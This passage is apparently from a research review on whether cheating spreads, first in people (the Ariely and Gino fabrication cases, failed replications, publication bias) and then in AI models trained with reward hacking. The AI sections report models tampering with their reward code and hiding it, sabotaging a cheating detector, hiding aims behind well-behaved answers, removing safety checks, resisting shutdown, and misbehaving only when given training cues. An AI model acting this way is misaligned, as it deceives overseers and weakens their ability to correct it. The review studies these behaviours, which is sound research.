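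The other signs also suggest fabrication. People often round large numbers, and many of the earlier readings ended in 00 or 000, but the new readings did so no more often than chance would predict. Half of the earlier readings for customers' first cars were in a different font and were near-copies of the other half. For example, each of the 22 customers with four cars in the first font had a counterpart in the second font whose readings were higher for all four cars, but by less than 1,000 miles. Someone had probably copied the rows and added a small random number to each reading.

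The spreadsheet can't show who fabricated the mileages. Ariely was the only author in touch with the insurer, so Data Colada's authors saw three possibilities: Ariely, someone in his laboratory, or someone at the company. In 2011, Ariely emailed Mazar a version of the file in which the result contradicted the paper's hypothesis. When she asked about it, he said he had accidentally switched the two groups' labels while making them more descriptive. By his own account he had edited the file, but relabelling groups is very different from inventing mileages.

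Inside Higher Ed reported in 2021 that Ariely acknowledges only he handled the earliest known version of the file, but emphatically denies making up the data. He said the insurer had collected the data and he no longer had records of his dealings with the company. The insurer, The Hartford, told NPR that someone altered its data after it gave them to Ariely and before the paper appeared (*Did two honesty researchers fabricate their data?*). According to Fountain (2023), the company also said it had supplied data on only about 3,700 policies. If this is right, copying every row once would have produced only about 7,400 policies, so thousands of others must have come from somewhere else. The company has its own reputation to protect, but its account fits the anomalies.

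Duke University has not published the results of its inquiry. An encyclopedia entry, *Dan Ariely*, says it ended in 2024 after three years and gives the inquiry's conclusions only as Ariely described them. He said it found the data to be false but found no evidence that he had knowingly used false data. Ariely was still a professor at Duke in September 2026, when *Data Colada Accuses Duke’s Dan Ariely Of Tampering With Data* (Ethier, 2026) reported on a second case.

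That case concerned a 2002 paper on deadlines by Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch. In one of its experiments, 20 people had a single final deadline for three proofreading tasks. *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)* (2026), another Data Colada post, shows that 18 of the 20 had exactly the same scores on all three tasks as another participant. Wertenbroch, who says he never had access to the data, found the evidence convincing and asked the journal to retract the paper. The journal retracted it on 2 September 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke’s Dan Ariely retracted* (2026). Ariely said that the data could not be trusted and that he was not sure how this had happened. The paper was not about dishonesty, but it is a further reason to check any result that relies on data only Ariely handled.

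### The Gino case

Two years after the insurance analysis, *Data Falsificada (Part 1)* (2023) reported that someone had also tampered with the first study in the signing paper. Gino was the only author involved in collecting and analysing that study's data. The spreadsheet listed participants by group and then by number, but a few rows were out of order, and those rows showed a huge effect in the predicted direction. Excel keeps a hidden record of the order in which it calculates formulas, which doesn't change when someone moves a row. This record suggested that someone had moved several participants from one group to another.

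The same researchers made similar allegations about three more of Gino's papers, published in 2014, 2015 and 2020. Two of these matter for spillover. The 2014 paper, by Gino and Scott Wiltermuth, claimed that people who cheat become more creative afterwards because they feel less bound by rules. The 2015 paper claimed that acting inauthentically makes people feel immoral, which resembles Gino, Norton and Ariely's explanation of why women cheated more when they wore fake sunglasses. Journals have retracted all four papers.

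Harvard's investigators compared the published data with the original survey files or with files from research assistants. According to The Harvard Crimson, Harvard called the signing study invalid in its retraction request because altered data had affected the significance of the findings. The investigation also found 104 altered rows of ratings in the 2020 paper, according to a 2024 Data Colada post. One participant had answered seven questions about how morally impure she felt with 3, 4, 5, 4, 4, 5 and 4, but the published file listed her answers as 1, 2, 3, 2, 2, 3 and 1. Comparing a participant's original answers with the published ones provides stronger evidence than odd patterns in a spreadsheet.

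Harvard placed Gino on leave in 2023, and she sued Harvard, her dean and the Data Colada bloggers for $25 million. She denies any misconduct. Harvard revoked her tenure in May 2025 and has also countersued her for defamation over a dataset she put forward in her defence. Harvard alleges that someone last saved the file in September 2023 and then changed its date to July 2010 (Poets&Quants, 2025).

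*Metadata Falsificada* (Simonsohn, 2026) explains the reasoning of Harvard's forensic expert. Excel stores the time of the last save inside the file, and a Mac stores a second date in its own catalogue. Saving the file updates both dates, while copying it updates only the Mac's, so the Mac's date can be later than Excel's but should never be earlier. For this file, the Mac's date was 13 years earlier. The expert also found that a research assistant had emailed Gino data on 98 people, and that less than 22 hours after saving the file, Gino sent her co-authors results based on 101. Gino says under oath that the disputed dataset is genuine, that she found it among materials from her old office, and that neither she nor anyone acting for her backdated it. Neither the expert nor Simonsohn is a neutral party, since Harvard hired the expert and Gino sued Simonsohn.

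On 2 November 2026, Judge Myong Joun ruled for Harvard on all eight of Gino's remaining claims without a trial. He found that Harvard's decision had a "substantial contemporaneous evidentiary basis" (Chavez, 2026, *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino’s Claims, Averting Trial*). He also found too little evidence that Harvard had discriminated against her because of her sex or revoked her tenure because she sued. He had already dismissed her defamation claims because she was a public figure and had not shown malice (Flaherty, 2026, *Judge Sides With Harvard in Gino’s Tenure Case*).

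Joun ruled on whether Harvard had acted honestly, on reasonable grounds and within its contract. He stressed that he was not deciding whether Gino had committed research misconduct. A university could meet those standards and still be wrong about who changed the data, so the ruling adds little to the scientific evidence.

Chavez and Devine Guzmán (2026) reported on 30 November, in *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling*, that Gino has asked Joun to reconsider only his ruling on the contract claim. She argues that he applied the wrong legal standard, that only the 2020 paper fell within Harvard's six-year limit on allegations, and that both sides' forensic experts disagreed with the timeline of computer files that Harvard used in its finding on that paper. The court has not yet ruled on Harvard's counterclaim or its separate allegation that she destroyed evidence,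 and has not entered a final judgment.

A time limit doesn't make old data reliable, though it may be a good defence in an employment dispute. Nobody should use published numbers that differ from participants' answers, whoever changed them. Who changed them matters mainly for deciding how far to trust other papers.

### The Ten Commandments

Mazar, Amir and Ariely (2008) claimed that a reminder of morality stops people from cheating. They asked students to recall either the Ten Commandments or ten books they had read in high school, then gave them a matrix task. Among students who could cheat, those who recalled the Commandments claimed to have solved 1.45 fewer matrices on average than those who recalled books.

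Verschuere and colleagues (2018) organised 25 repetitions of this experiment under a single preregistered plan. Their main analysis covered 19 of them, with 4,674 participants. Students who could cheat claimed 0.11 more grids after recalling the Commandments than after recalling books (95% confidence interval from 0.09 fewer to 0.31 more). Even a reduction of 0.09 grids, the largest in that interval, would be a small fraction of the original effect. In 2024, the *Journal of Marketing Research* published an expression of concern about whether the results of the 2008 paper replicate.

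The experiment was meant to support the theory that people cheat only as much as they can while still thinking of themselves as honest. This would limit how far cheating escalates, since large lies are harder to reconcile with a good opinion of oneself. The failed replication removes some support for the theory but doesn't refute it. The partial lying that other teams found in die-roll tasks still fits the theory, though a wish to look honest to others could also explain it.

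### Publication bias in dishonesty research

Besides fraud in individual papers, publication bias can distort a whole field. Bartoš examined 286 statistical tests from 99 articles on dishonesty and found that 193 were significant at the 5% level. The results were concentrated just past the threshold for significance, a sign of publication bias. From this pattern, he estimated that only about 8.2% of all the tests researchers had run, including unpublished ones, would be significant.

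This estimate implies an upper limit on how many of the significant results are false. Suppose researchers ran 1,000 tests and 82 were significant. In the worst case, 966 of the tests were for effects that don't exist, and 5% of these, or about 48, were significant by chance. The other 34 were for real effects, and all were significant. Then 48 of the 82 significant results, or 59%, would be false. This upper limit is imprecise, with an interval from 22% to 100%.

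Bartoš also tested whether the results within each article were too similar. Even if every study in an article tests a real effect, chance should make some results much stronger than others. When they all fall just past the threshold for statistical significance, the researchers may have left out failures or adjusted their analyses. Of the 61 articles with more than one test, 11 had results that were too similar, compared with about three expected by chance.

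He coded all the tests himself, but his conclusions barely changed when he replaced a quarter of them with simulated results from good studies. The articles all appeared before 2019, so newer work may be better. He also warns that his results don't discredit any particular article, and he cites some successful replications. Most importantly, he chose articles that used the common cheating tasks, and few of them tested whether cheating leads to more cheating, so the smaller literature on spillover could be better or worse.

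### Setting aside Gino and Ariely

Having Gino or Ariely as an author doesn't discredit a study. Many other people designed, ran and wrote up research with one of them. The Data Colada bloggers say that none of Ariely's co-authors fabricated the insurance data, and that to their knowledge none of Gino's co-authors helped collect the data for the four studies they examined. *Data Falsificada (Part 2)* (2023) reports that some of Gino's 148 co-authors began a joint effort that year to disclose where the data in their papers had come from.

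Still, even a moderate chance of fabrication takes away much of a study's value as evidence. Suppose an effect has a 20% chance of being real, and a study would give a positive result 80% of the time if the effect is real and 5% of the time if it isn't. A positive result then raises the chance that the effect is real to 80%. If there is also a 20% chance that someone made up the data to show the effect, the same result raises it to only 47%. This is why independent replications matter so much, even for papers that nobody has accused of fabrication.

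The table lists the main studies on escalation, then self-justification, then spillover. "Unconfirmed" means it is unclear which team member collected the data.

| Study | Main finding | Who collected or supplied the data | Known retraction | Known replication by others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garrett, Lazzaro, Ariely and Sharot (2016) | Self-serving lies grow | Garrett | No | None |
| Reis, Pfister and Foerster (2022) | Lies about die rolls don't grow | Authors' team | No | None |
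| Welsh, Ordóñez and colleagues (2015) | People cheat more when temptation grows gradually | Authors' team | No | None |
| Köbis and colleagues (2017) | Severe bribery is more common when the chance is sudden | Authors' team | No | None |
| Gino and Bazerman (2009) | People overlook others' cheating when it grows gradually | Unconfirmed | No | None |
| Mills (1958) | Cheaters become more lenient towards cheating | Mills | No | Similar result in Shu, Gino and Bazerman |
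| Festinger and Carlsmith (1959) | People paid less for a lie change their opinion more | Authors' team | No | Related free-choice effect failed in 39 laboratories |
| Shu, Gino and Bazerman (2011) | Cheaters excuse cheating and forget moral rules | Unconfirmed | No | None |
| Chance, Norton, Gino and Ariely (2011) | Cheaters overestimate their ability | Unconfirmed | No | Only by the same team |
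| Kouchaki and Gino (2016) | Memories of one's own misdeeds fade | Unconfirmed | No | Failed for imagined misdeeds |
| Galeotti, Saucet and Villeval (2020) | People forget cheating when it is useful to forget | Authors' team | No | None |
| Gino, Norton and Ariely (2010) | Wearing fake sunglasses increases cheating | Unconfirmed | No | None |
| Gino and Wiltermuth (2014) | Cheating makes people more creative | Not Wiltermuth, according to Data Colada | Yes | None |
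| Peysakhovich and Rand (2016) | Habits of selfishness carry over to new games | Authors' team | No | Only by the same team |
| Galeotti, Maggian and Villeval (2021) | Passengers are less honest after ticket inspections | Authors' team | No | None |
| Pierce and Snyder (2008) | Vehicle inspectors adopt a new garage's leniency | Emissions test records | No | None |
| Dimmock, Gerken and Graham (2018) | Misconduct spreads between financial advisers | Misconduct records | No | None |
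| Goerg, Himmler and König (2024) | Seeing one norm broken leads people to break others | Authors' team | No | None |
| Liu, Peng and Wang (2026) | Plagiarists make worse judges | Dissertations and court records | No | None |
| Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024) | A bad deed has no average effect on later wrongdoing | 18 effects from earlier experiments | No | Not applicable |

Almost none of these findings has an independent replication. That would be a serious weakness even if nobody had ever fabricated data.

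If we set aside every paper with Gino or Ariely as an author, the evidence for a modest general trait of honesty hardly changes, because it comes from personality questionnaires, school tests and laboratory tasks run by other people. The link between cheating at school and misconduct at work also remains, though it is still hard to tell whether one causes the other. The other findings that remain are that people adjust quickly to what a new workplace allows, that replications of moral licensing have failed, and that the evidence is mixed on whether bankers cheat more when they think about their jobs.

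The evidence on escalation shrinks more. Without the 2016 brain study, no experiment in the table shows lies growing while the temptation stays the same. The studies of gradual temptation by Welsh and by Köbis and their colleagues remain, but their results contradict each other. Excluding the brain study is probably too strict, since Garrett, not Ariely, collected its data.

Most of the experiments on actual cheating that were cited for self-justification can no longer be relied on. The exceptions are Mills's study, in which the children chose whether to cheat, and the 2020 study of forgetting by Galeotti and colleagues. The claim that cheating itself makes people more tolerant of cheating is plausible but poorly supported.

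We can no longer rely on the sunglasses experiment, which was the most striking evidence for spillover, the idea that a small dishonesty leads to cheating elsewhere. The pooled experiments on bad deeds found no such effect on average, and excluding positive results like this one can't make the average more favourable to spillover. The remaining experiments show that selfishness can carry over between games and that seeing others break norms can affect people, but none shows that profiting from one's own cheating makes a person less honest in another setting.

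Most of the papers we set aside supported the idea that dishonesty leads to more dishonesty. Removing them weakens the evidence for that idea but does not show that it is false. The remaining experiments are often too small, or too different from rewarded cheating, to rule out a modest effect.

### Are the scandals themselves evidence of escalation?

Scientific fraud can look like an example of small cheats growing into large ones. Diederik Stapel, a Dutch social psychologist, invented data for dozens of papers before he was exposed in 2011. In his memoir *Ontsporing* ("Derailment", 2012), he describes first changing a few numbers in real data and later inventing whole experiments.

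As with the corporate frauds described earlier, we know Stapel's story because it ended badly. Someone who changes two numbers and then stops is unlikely to write about it. Daniele Fanelli's 2009 meta-analysis of surveys found that about 2% of scientists admitted to having fabricated, falsified or altered data at least once. Very few of them can have gone as far as Stapel, but such surveys can't show how many stopped after the first time.

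Even if Stapel's account is accurate, repeated cheating may not be why he became bolder. As he became more senior, students and colleagues may have been less willing to question data he said he had collected himself. His fraud could then have grown because he had more opportunity, even if his attitude to dishonesty had not changed.

The Ariely and Gino cases are even weaker evidence, because nobody has publicly established who fabricated or altered the data, and both deny responsibility. The known anomalies also don't show a gradual slide. The anomalies in the 2002 deadlines paper were already extensive, ten years before the signing paper appeared. In Gino's case, Data Colada reported the four studies for which it had the strongest evidence, so the dates of those studies can't show whether any tampering grew over time.

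## 2024 to 2026: AI models rewarded for cheating and tested elsewhere

Researchers can nearly run the ideal experiment on AI models, though no experiment on people has come close to it. They make two copies of a model, reward one for cheating, train the other on the same tasks without that reward, and then test both on something else. The copies start out identical, so a lasting trait can't explain any later difference between them. Several such experiments have found that rewarded cheating makes models behave worse on other tasks, including some tests of honesty. The effect is often narrow, though, and depends on the model, how it learns to cheat and its instructions during training.

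Two copies of a model given the same training still end up slightly different, because training involves random choices such as the order of the tasks. Collecting a thousand answers from one trained model is therefore more like questioning one person repeatedly than surveying a thousand people. To separate the effect of cheating from chance, researchers have to repeat the whole training several times, which is expensive.

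### From flattery to tampering with the reward

In 2024, Carson Denison and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published an early test, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*. They used reinforcement learning to train a model on a series of tasks in which it could earn rewards dishonestly. It could do this in the first task by agreeing with the user's political views, and in a later one by altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. The researchers then gave it a task left out of training, in which it could edit the code that calculated its reward.

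The model edited that code in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14%, and in 7 of them it also tried to hide the change. A model without the earlier training never edited the code in 100,000 trials. The difference wasn't due to chance, but the effect was tiny. The final task also resembled the earlier ones, because in each the model could get a score it hadn't earned. The experiment suggests that mild cheating can lead to more serious cheating of a similar kind, but it provides little evidence about honesty elsewhere.

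### Anthropic's coding experiment

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a broader test, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They chose coding tasks with known loopholes from those Anthropic uses to train its own models. The model earned a reward when its code passed tests, and it could also earn it by interfering with the tests instead of solving the problem. The researchers told the model about the loopholes beforehand, either in its instructions or by training it on artificial documents that described them.

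As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave on tasks unrelated to passing tests, although nobody had rewarded it for doing so. When the researchers asked simple questions, such as what its goals were, half of its responses included private reasoning about how to look well-behaved while hiding other aims. When it worked on the research project's own code, it tried in 12% of cases to weaken a tool for detecting cheating. It also cooperated with people who had harmful plans.

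The hidden aims are the most direct evidence on honesty, because the model's reasoning contradicted what it told the user. The sabotage and the cooperation with harmful plans are serious, but a model could do both openly, so they do not by themselves show dishonesty.

The researchers then gave the model ordinary safety training, using prompts that resembled everyday chat. This repaired its behaviour in chat but not in longer tasks where it acted on its own. More varied safety training worked better, as did closing the loopholes so that the model could not cheat.

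Inoculation prompting, which here meant adding one line to the training instructions to say that cheating was acceptable, also reduced the other misbehaviour, by 75% to 90%, although the model still cheated on more than 99% of the coding tasks. The model performed the same acts for the same reward with and without that line, so rewarded cheating alone can't explain why the misbehaviour spread, which also depended on what the cheating meant in context.

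### An independent replication

MacDiarmid and colleagues used private models and training tasks, which outsiders can't check. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, built a public version of the setup and trained Llama-3.3-70B, which anyone can download. Their 103 coding problems had deliberately incorrect tests, so an honest solution would normally fail and the model had to cheat to earn the reward. The instructions included hints on how to cheat.

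They ran the training five times and combined ten measures of misbehaviour into one score. The score rose as the models learned to cheat. It stayed low in models that trained on a version without loopholes, and in models that cheated just as much but had an inoculation prompt.

The inoculated models are a more informative comparison than the models trained without loopholes. If the version without loopholes kept the incorrect tests, its models could almost never earn a reward, and training may have changed them very little. A difference between them and the models that cheated without inoculation could then be an effect of any successful training, whether or not it involved cheating. The inoculated models earned rewards by cheating, so successful training can't explain why they behaved better than the other models that cheated.

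Only two of the ten measures are mainly about honesty. One tests whether the model deceives a user unprompted, and the other tests whether its private reasoning matches its answer. The rest include helping with harmful requests, using blackmail to stop a monitoring system, and framing a colleague for breaking the rules. Framing someone is also dishonest, but a rise in the combined score could reflect general harmfulness as much as a loss of honesty.

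### A lax grader and a strict one

An OpenAI experiment comes closer to the ideal design and measures honesty more clearly. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) compared two copies of a model from the company's o3-mini family, both trained on the same programming tasks. One copy had a lax grader that did not detect when the model altered the tests, and by the end of training that copy cheated about 80% of the time. The other had a strict grader and hardly ever tried to cheat.

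Neither copy gave any malicious answers to 44 general questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. The researchers then used three more specific tests:

| Test | Model with the lax grader, compared with the strict one |
|---|---|
| Questions that need a tool the model doesn't have | More often gave a confident answer anyway |
| Questions about events after its training data ends | No more likely to invent an answer |
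| Tasks where safety checks get in the way of its goal | More often removed the checks |

The first two are tests of honesty, and the model got worse on only one of them. That test resembles the original cheating, because in both, the model presents unfinished work as done. Like Burton's reanalysis of the schoolchildren, then, the experiment supports the idea that dishonesty spreads to similar situations better than the idea that it spreads everywhere.

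Part of the gap on the first test arose because false confidence fell during training under the strict grader, as well as rising under the lax one. For example, if both copies had started at 30%, and the copy under the lax grader had ended at 40% and the other at 20%, the gap would be 20 percentage points, but rewarded cheating would have raised false confidence by only 10. The experiment also compared only one copy under each grader, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

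### Copying bad examples

Researchers can also fine-tune a model, which means training it to copy written examples. This doesn't test rewarded cheating directly, because the model isn't rewarded for breaking a rule. But it takes less compute than reinforcement learning, and most of what we know about how bad behaviour spreads in models comes from it.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained security flaws and didn't warn about them. The model then praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and lied about facts in conversations unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, meaning broad bad behaviour that appears after training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour.

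They also trained models on two comparison sets. One contained secure code, and the other contained the same insecure code as the main set, but the user had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as a lesson on computer security. Neither set made the models broadly misaligned in the tests, so the insecure code alone did not cause the effect.

In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Mia Taylor and colleagues used examples that were closer to cheating. They fine-tuned models on more than a thousand answers that exploited the scoring method on small, harmless tasks, such as writing a poem. The models then exploited scoring methods on new tasks. GPT-4.1 also misbehaved in unrelated ways, such as trying to avoid a shutdown, but not every model did.

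Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of cheating on coding tests. It got worse on all three of their specific tests, including the one on inventing facts, but still gave no malicious answers to the general questions. Training with the lax grader had not increased invented facts, but that experiment used a different model, so the training method may not explain the difference.

They also used reinforcement learning to reward models for giving bad advice or writing insecure code, and the models became broadly misaligned. Since a reward is just a number and gives a model far less to copy than an example answer does, this result suggests that models can become broadly misaligned without malicious text to imitate. The effect was stronger in a version of o3-mini without safety training. But rewarding harmful advice is different from failing to detect cheating, so the result doesn't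 establish that ordinary reward hacking has such a broad effect.

Even harmless examples that involve no cheating can cause emergent misalignment. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a model to express unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. This made it misaligned in other conversations, while training it to express popular tastes did not. Misbehavior after training on cheating may therefore come from something other than the dishonesty, such as how odd the examples are.

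### A character the model already knows

OpenAI's explanation for emergent misalignment is that models learn to imitate many characters from the text they first train on, including villains and people who give terrible advice as a joke. Training on bad advice then strengthens the characters most likely to give it, and the model picks up their other habits.

Wang and colleagues looked for these characters in the model's internal activity. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks this activity down into separate features, many of which correspond to a recognisable topic or style. They then took four steps:

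1. They measured how active each of 2.1 million features was before and after fine-tuning on bad examples.
2. They selected the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most.
3. They turned these features up in the original GPT-4o and down in the misaligned versions, to see whether behaviour changed.
4. They read the texts that activated the most influential features.

Researchers found ten features that made the original model misaligned when turned up and made the misaligned models behave better when turned down. The strongest, which they named the "toxic persona", responds to the speech of morally dubious characters, and several of the others respond to sarcasm. After training, the private reasoning of some reasoning models included mentions of a "bad boy persona".

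Turning a feature up shows that it can cause misbehaviour, but training may have caused the misbehaviour in some other way. Misaligned models behaved better when researchers turned the feature down, which is better evidence that the models depended on it. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar results in four openly available models. Turning up a single feature made as many as 62% of answers misaligned, and turning such features down in misaligned models almost restored normal behaviour. The researchers linked these features to web pages with stories about villains and domination.

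The evidence is weaker for rewarded cheating. The toxic persona feature was more active in the GPT-4o trained to copy examples of cheating than in the original model, but less active than in models trained on bad advice. Turning the feature up in the original model made it invent more facts and remove more safety checks, but did not make it more likely to answer confidently without the necessary tool. Turning up a separate feature, which is active in conversations where one character deceives another, did make that more likely. Answering confidently without the tool is the kind of dishonesty closest to cheating, so that kind may not depend on the toxic persona.

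This account combines spillover with something like a general trait. If it is right, the model has dispositions that affect its conduct in many settings, and training in one setting can strengthen them.

### Telling the model that cheating is allowed

An experiment that involved no misconduct shows most clearly how inoculation prompting works. Tan and colleagues trained a model on maths questions with answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, and it learned both habits. When they added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example, the model still learned to use capitals, but it answered in English once they removed the instruction.

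They suggest that the instruction makes Spanish unsurprising, so training pushes the model less towards speaking Spanish in general. They found the same effect with insecure code and with Taylor and colleagues' examples of cheating. An instruction that described the model as malicious prevented most of the wider misbehaviour. For insecure code, an instruction that mentioned subtle errors also worked, but a similar one that didn't mention errors failed.

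Inoculation limited how far the behaviour spread, but the models still wrote insecure code or cheated after the researchers removed the instruction.

Jose and Stastny tested whether a model needs the instruction during training, or whether it is enough to teach it beforehand that cheating is acceptable. They trained Llama on about 56,000 artificial documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. Afterwards, the model expressed approval of reward hacking, defended it in debates and rated its own cheating more favourably. They then rewarded it for cheating on the coding tasks.

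The new belief did not make the model behave better. Its misbehaviour score ended between 0.37 and 0.55 in the four training runs with the documents, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 in the five runs without them. Only one of the 126 ways to divide nine runs into groups of four and five puts the four highest scores in the group of four, so the probability of this result by chance is 1/126, or about 0.008. The documents had already made the model somewhat worse on the blackmail test before it was rewarded for any cheating, but the difference between the groups remained when the researchers left that test out.

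A model's stated opinion of cheating is therefore a poor guide to how rewarded cheating will affect it. Jose and Stastny think the model already linked reward hacking with bad behaviour, and that the documents changed its stated opinion without breaking this link. In another experiment, they used documents to link reward hacking with judging acts by their consequences, and the model reasoned that way more often after it learned to cheat. So this kind of training can affect what else changes when a model learns to cheat, but creating a link seems easier than removing one.

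Inoculation prompts don't always work either. Jose and Stastny cite an earlier replication on other models that found no measurable benefit. Prompts tend to protect better when they bring out the bad behaviour they describe, but *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that many fail to do so, perhaps because the original model refuses harmful requests.

### Misbehaviour that appears only in some contexts

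A model can pass the usual tests and still misbehave when a prompt resembles its training data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested models trained on insecure code that was either mixed with ordinary helpful answers or followed by them. They asked the models general questions, then repeated the questions with a cue from the training, such as an instruction to format the answer as code.

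| Model and training | Misaligned answers without a cue | With a cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code | Under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% insecure code | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1, 90% insecure code | Under 2.1% | 43.3% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 good answers | Almost none | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code for teaching | Almost none | 7.1% |

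Training on good answers afterwards removed nearly all of the problem, whereas mixing them into the original training only hid most of it. Wang and colleagues had found that just 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated the misalignment, but they did not use these cues, so the repair may have been less complete than it looked.

The last row suggests that Betley and colleagues' teaching examples were less harmless than they first seemed. GPT-4.1 misbehaved when a question resembled the teaching requests. GPT-4o hardly did, which is another sign that results from one model may not apply to another.

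Inoculation can also leave hidden misbehaviour. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with an instruction that called the code malicious. The trained model behaved much better when given no instruction, but misbehaved again when told it was a truthful assistant. Telling the original model the same thing had no such effect. Perhaps the trained model had learned to misbehave whenever its instructions described its character, whatever that character was.

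Their experiment most relevant to honesty used confident wrong answers to trivia questions. The model trained under an instruction to answer trivia incorrectly and everything else truthfully. After training on its own wrong answers, GPT-4.1 gave no misaligned replies to general questions when instructed to answer correctly. Under the original instruction, 11.6% of its replies were misaligned, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's answers. Reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own answers, so the lower figure may be the better guide to the effects of rewarded cheating.

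These replies count as misaligned because they are harmful or malicious, not because they are false. To test truthfulness, the researchers used a quiz on common misconceptions. A model trained on recipes, a fifth of which were for fish dishes containing poison, did as well as the original model, even though it gave harmful answers to some questions about the sea or fishing. By contrast, Betley and colleagues' broadly misaligned model got only 47.4% right, worse than before its training. Harmful behaviour and false answers can therefore spread separately. The quiz is an imperfect test of honesty, since a model can give a wrong answer without any deception.

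### When nobody describes the loopholes

MacDiarmid and colleagues and Jose and Stastny both explained to their models how to cheat, which developers of real models don't usually do. *Countdown-Code* (2026) criticises earlier demonstrations for relying on such interventions, because they may not reflect how misbehaviour arises in ordinary training. Describing the loopholes could also affect what spreads, because documents about reward hacking may lead the model to group several separate tricks as one kind of misconduct and then connect it with other kinds.

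The limited evidence from models that found loopholes on their own suggests a narrower effect. Some researchers have trained openly available models on many different coding tasks with loopholes, without telling the models about the loopholes. The models cheated reliably and tried similar tricks on new coding tasks, but showed almost no broader misalignment. OpenAI's model with the lax grader also gave no malicious answers to general questions, though it became more deceptive about missing tools. However, these experiments also differed from Anthropic's in their models and tasks, so we can't be sure the descriptions caused the difference. A direct test would train two copies of one model on the same tasks, describing the loopholes to only one of them, until both cheated equally often.

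Reward hacking still occurs when new models are trained. According to *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, early versions of the model tended to exploit flaws in their training tasks. In some coding tasks, the model was supposed to repair a program but could find and copy the published repair. The developers used another AI agent to search the tasks for loopholes, closed those it found, and repeated the search until it found no more. Like proper supervision of school exams, this should prevent cheating in those tasks, and therefore any spillover from it, provided the agent didn't miss a loophole.

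### Asking a cheating model to confess

If rewarded cheating destroyed a model's honesty, the model should also lie when asked whether it had cheated. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (December 2025), OpenAI researchers tested a way to keep models honest about this. After each answer, the model wrote a second report on whether it had followed its instructions. A separate grader rewarded this confession only for honesty, and nothing the model confessed could reduce the reward for its main answer. A model that had cheated could therefore keep that reward and earn more by admitting it had cheated.

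Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of all cases, including those where it had nothing to confess. If the model misbehaved in 20% of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess to 4.4 / 20 = 22% of its misbehaviour. Some of these failures may have been honest mistakes, since a model can't confess to an error it hasn't noticed.

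The experiment shows that a model can cheat in its main answer and still report on it truthfully. But the researchers rewarded honest confessions directly, so we can't tell whether the model would have stayed honest in its reports without that reward. A truthful confession in a separate report also doesn't mean that the model would be open with a user who didn't ask for one.

### Past conduct within one conversation

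All these experiments change a model by training it. Researchers can also test whether past conduct affects a model's next choice within a single conversation, which is closer to the experiments on moral licensing. In *Echoes of Deeds*, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026) gave eight small, openly available models a short history of a person and asked them to choose what that person would do next. In one example, the model played Alex, who had received €30 by mistake and could return all, half or none of it. Alex's history was good, neutral or bad, and was unrelated to the money.

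A good history generally made the models more likely to choose the honest or kind option, a pattern called positive consistency. No model showed clear licensing. Bad histories had little effect, and in one model they led to slightly better choices, as moral compensation would predict. The gap between good and bad histories ranged from 0.1 percentage points in one model to 15.4 in another (95% confidence interval 6.8 to 24.6).

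The models may have continued the story in the most likely way, since a reader would also expect a kind person to return the money. The models had not done any of the earlier deeds or gained anything from them. To test rewarded cheating, researchers would let a model cheat on a task, tell it that it had earned full marks, and then measure its honesty on an unrelated question later in the same conversation. A second copy of the model would do the same task without a chance to cheat and be told the same thing about its marks.

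## Which human findings carry over to trained models

Several researchers explain the results of experiments on AI models by comparing a model that earns rewards by cheating to a person who comes to see himself as a cheat. They argue that cheating spreads to other behavior, but they base this mostly on everyday ideas about character rather than on the human experiments. Others think the comparison is misleading because reinforcement learning can shape a model in ways that experience never shapes a person.

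### A model that takes itself for a cheat

Dario Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, makes the most direct comparison. He runs Anthropic, whose coding experiment he is explaining. His argument has three steps:

1. Anthropic's model, Claude, cheated in training although its instructions told it not to.
2. Claude decided that it must be a "bad person".
3. It then took up other destructive behaviour that goes with being a bad person.

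He concludes that developers should tell the model it may cheat, because this preserves its view of itself as good. The idea that the model draws conclusions about itself from how it acts is close to Bem's self-perception theory, but the model's behaviour doesn't show that this happened. Training could have changed how Claude behaves in many settings without Claude drawing any conclusion about itself.

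Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give a version for Anthropic that resembles OpenAI's explanation of emergent misalignment and doesn't need a moment of self-judgement:

1. From human writing, a model learns to imitate many characters and picks up which traits go together.
2. Later training turns one of these characters, the Assistant, into the one that answers users. Rewarding an answer makes the Assistant more like the characters who would have given it.
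3. Someone who cheats without being asked is more likely than most people to be subversive or malicious.
4. So rewarding a model for cheating makes the Assistant more subversive or malicious in general.

The key question in Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a summary for general readers, is "What sort of person cheats on coding tasks?" An outsider asks this about the model, whereas in Bem's theory people ask it about themselves. Training moves the model towards the kind of character a reader would think wrote the answer.

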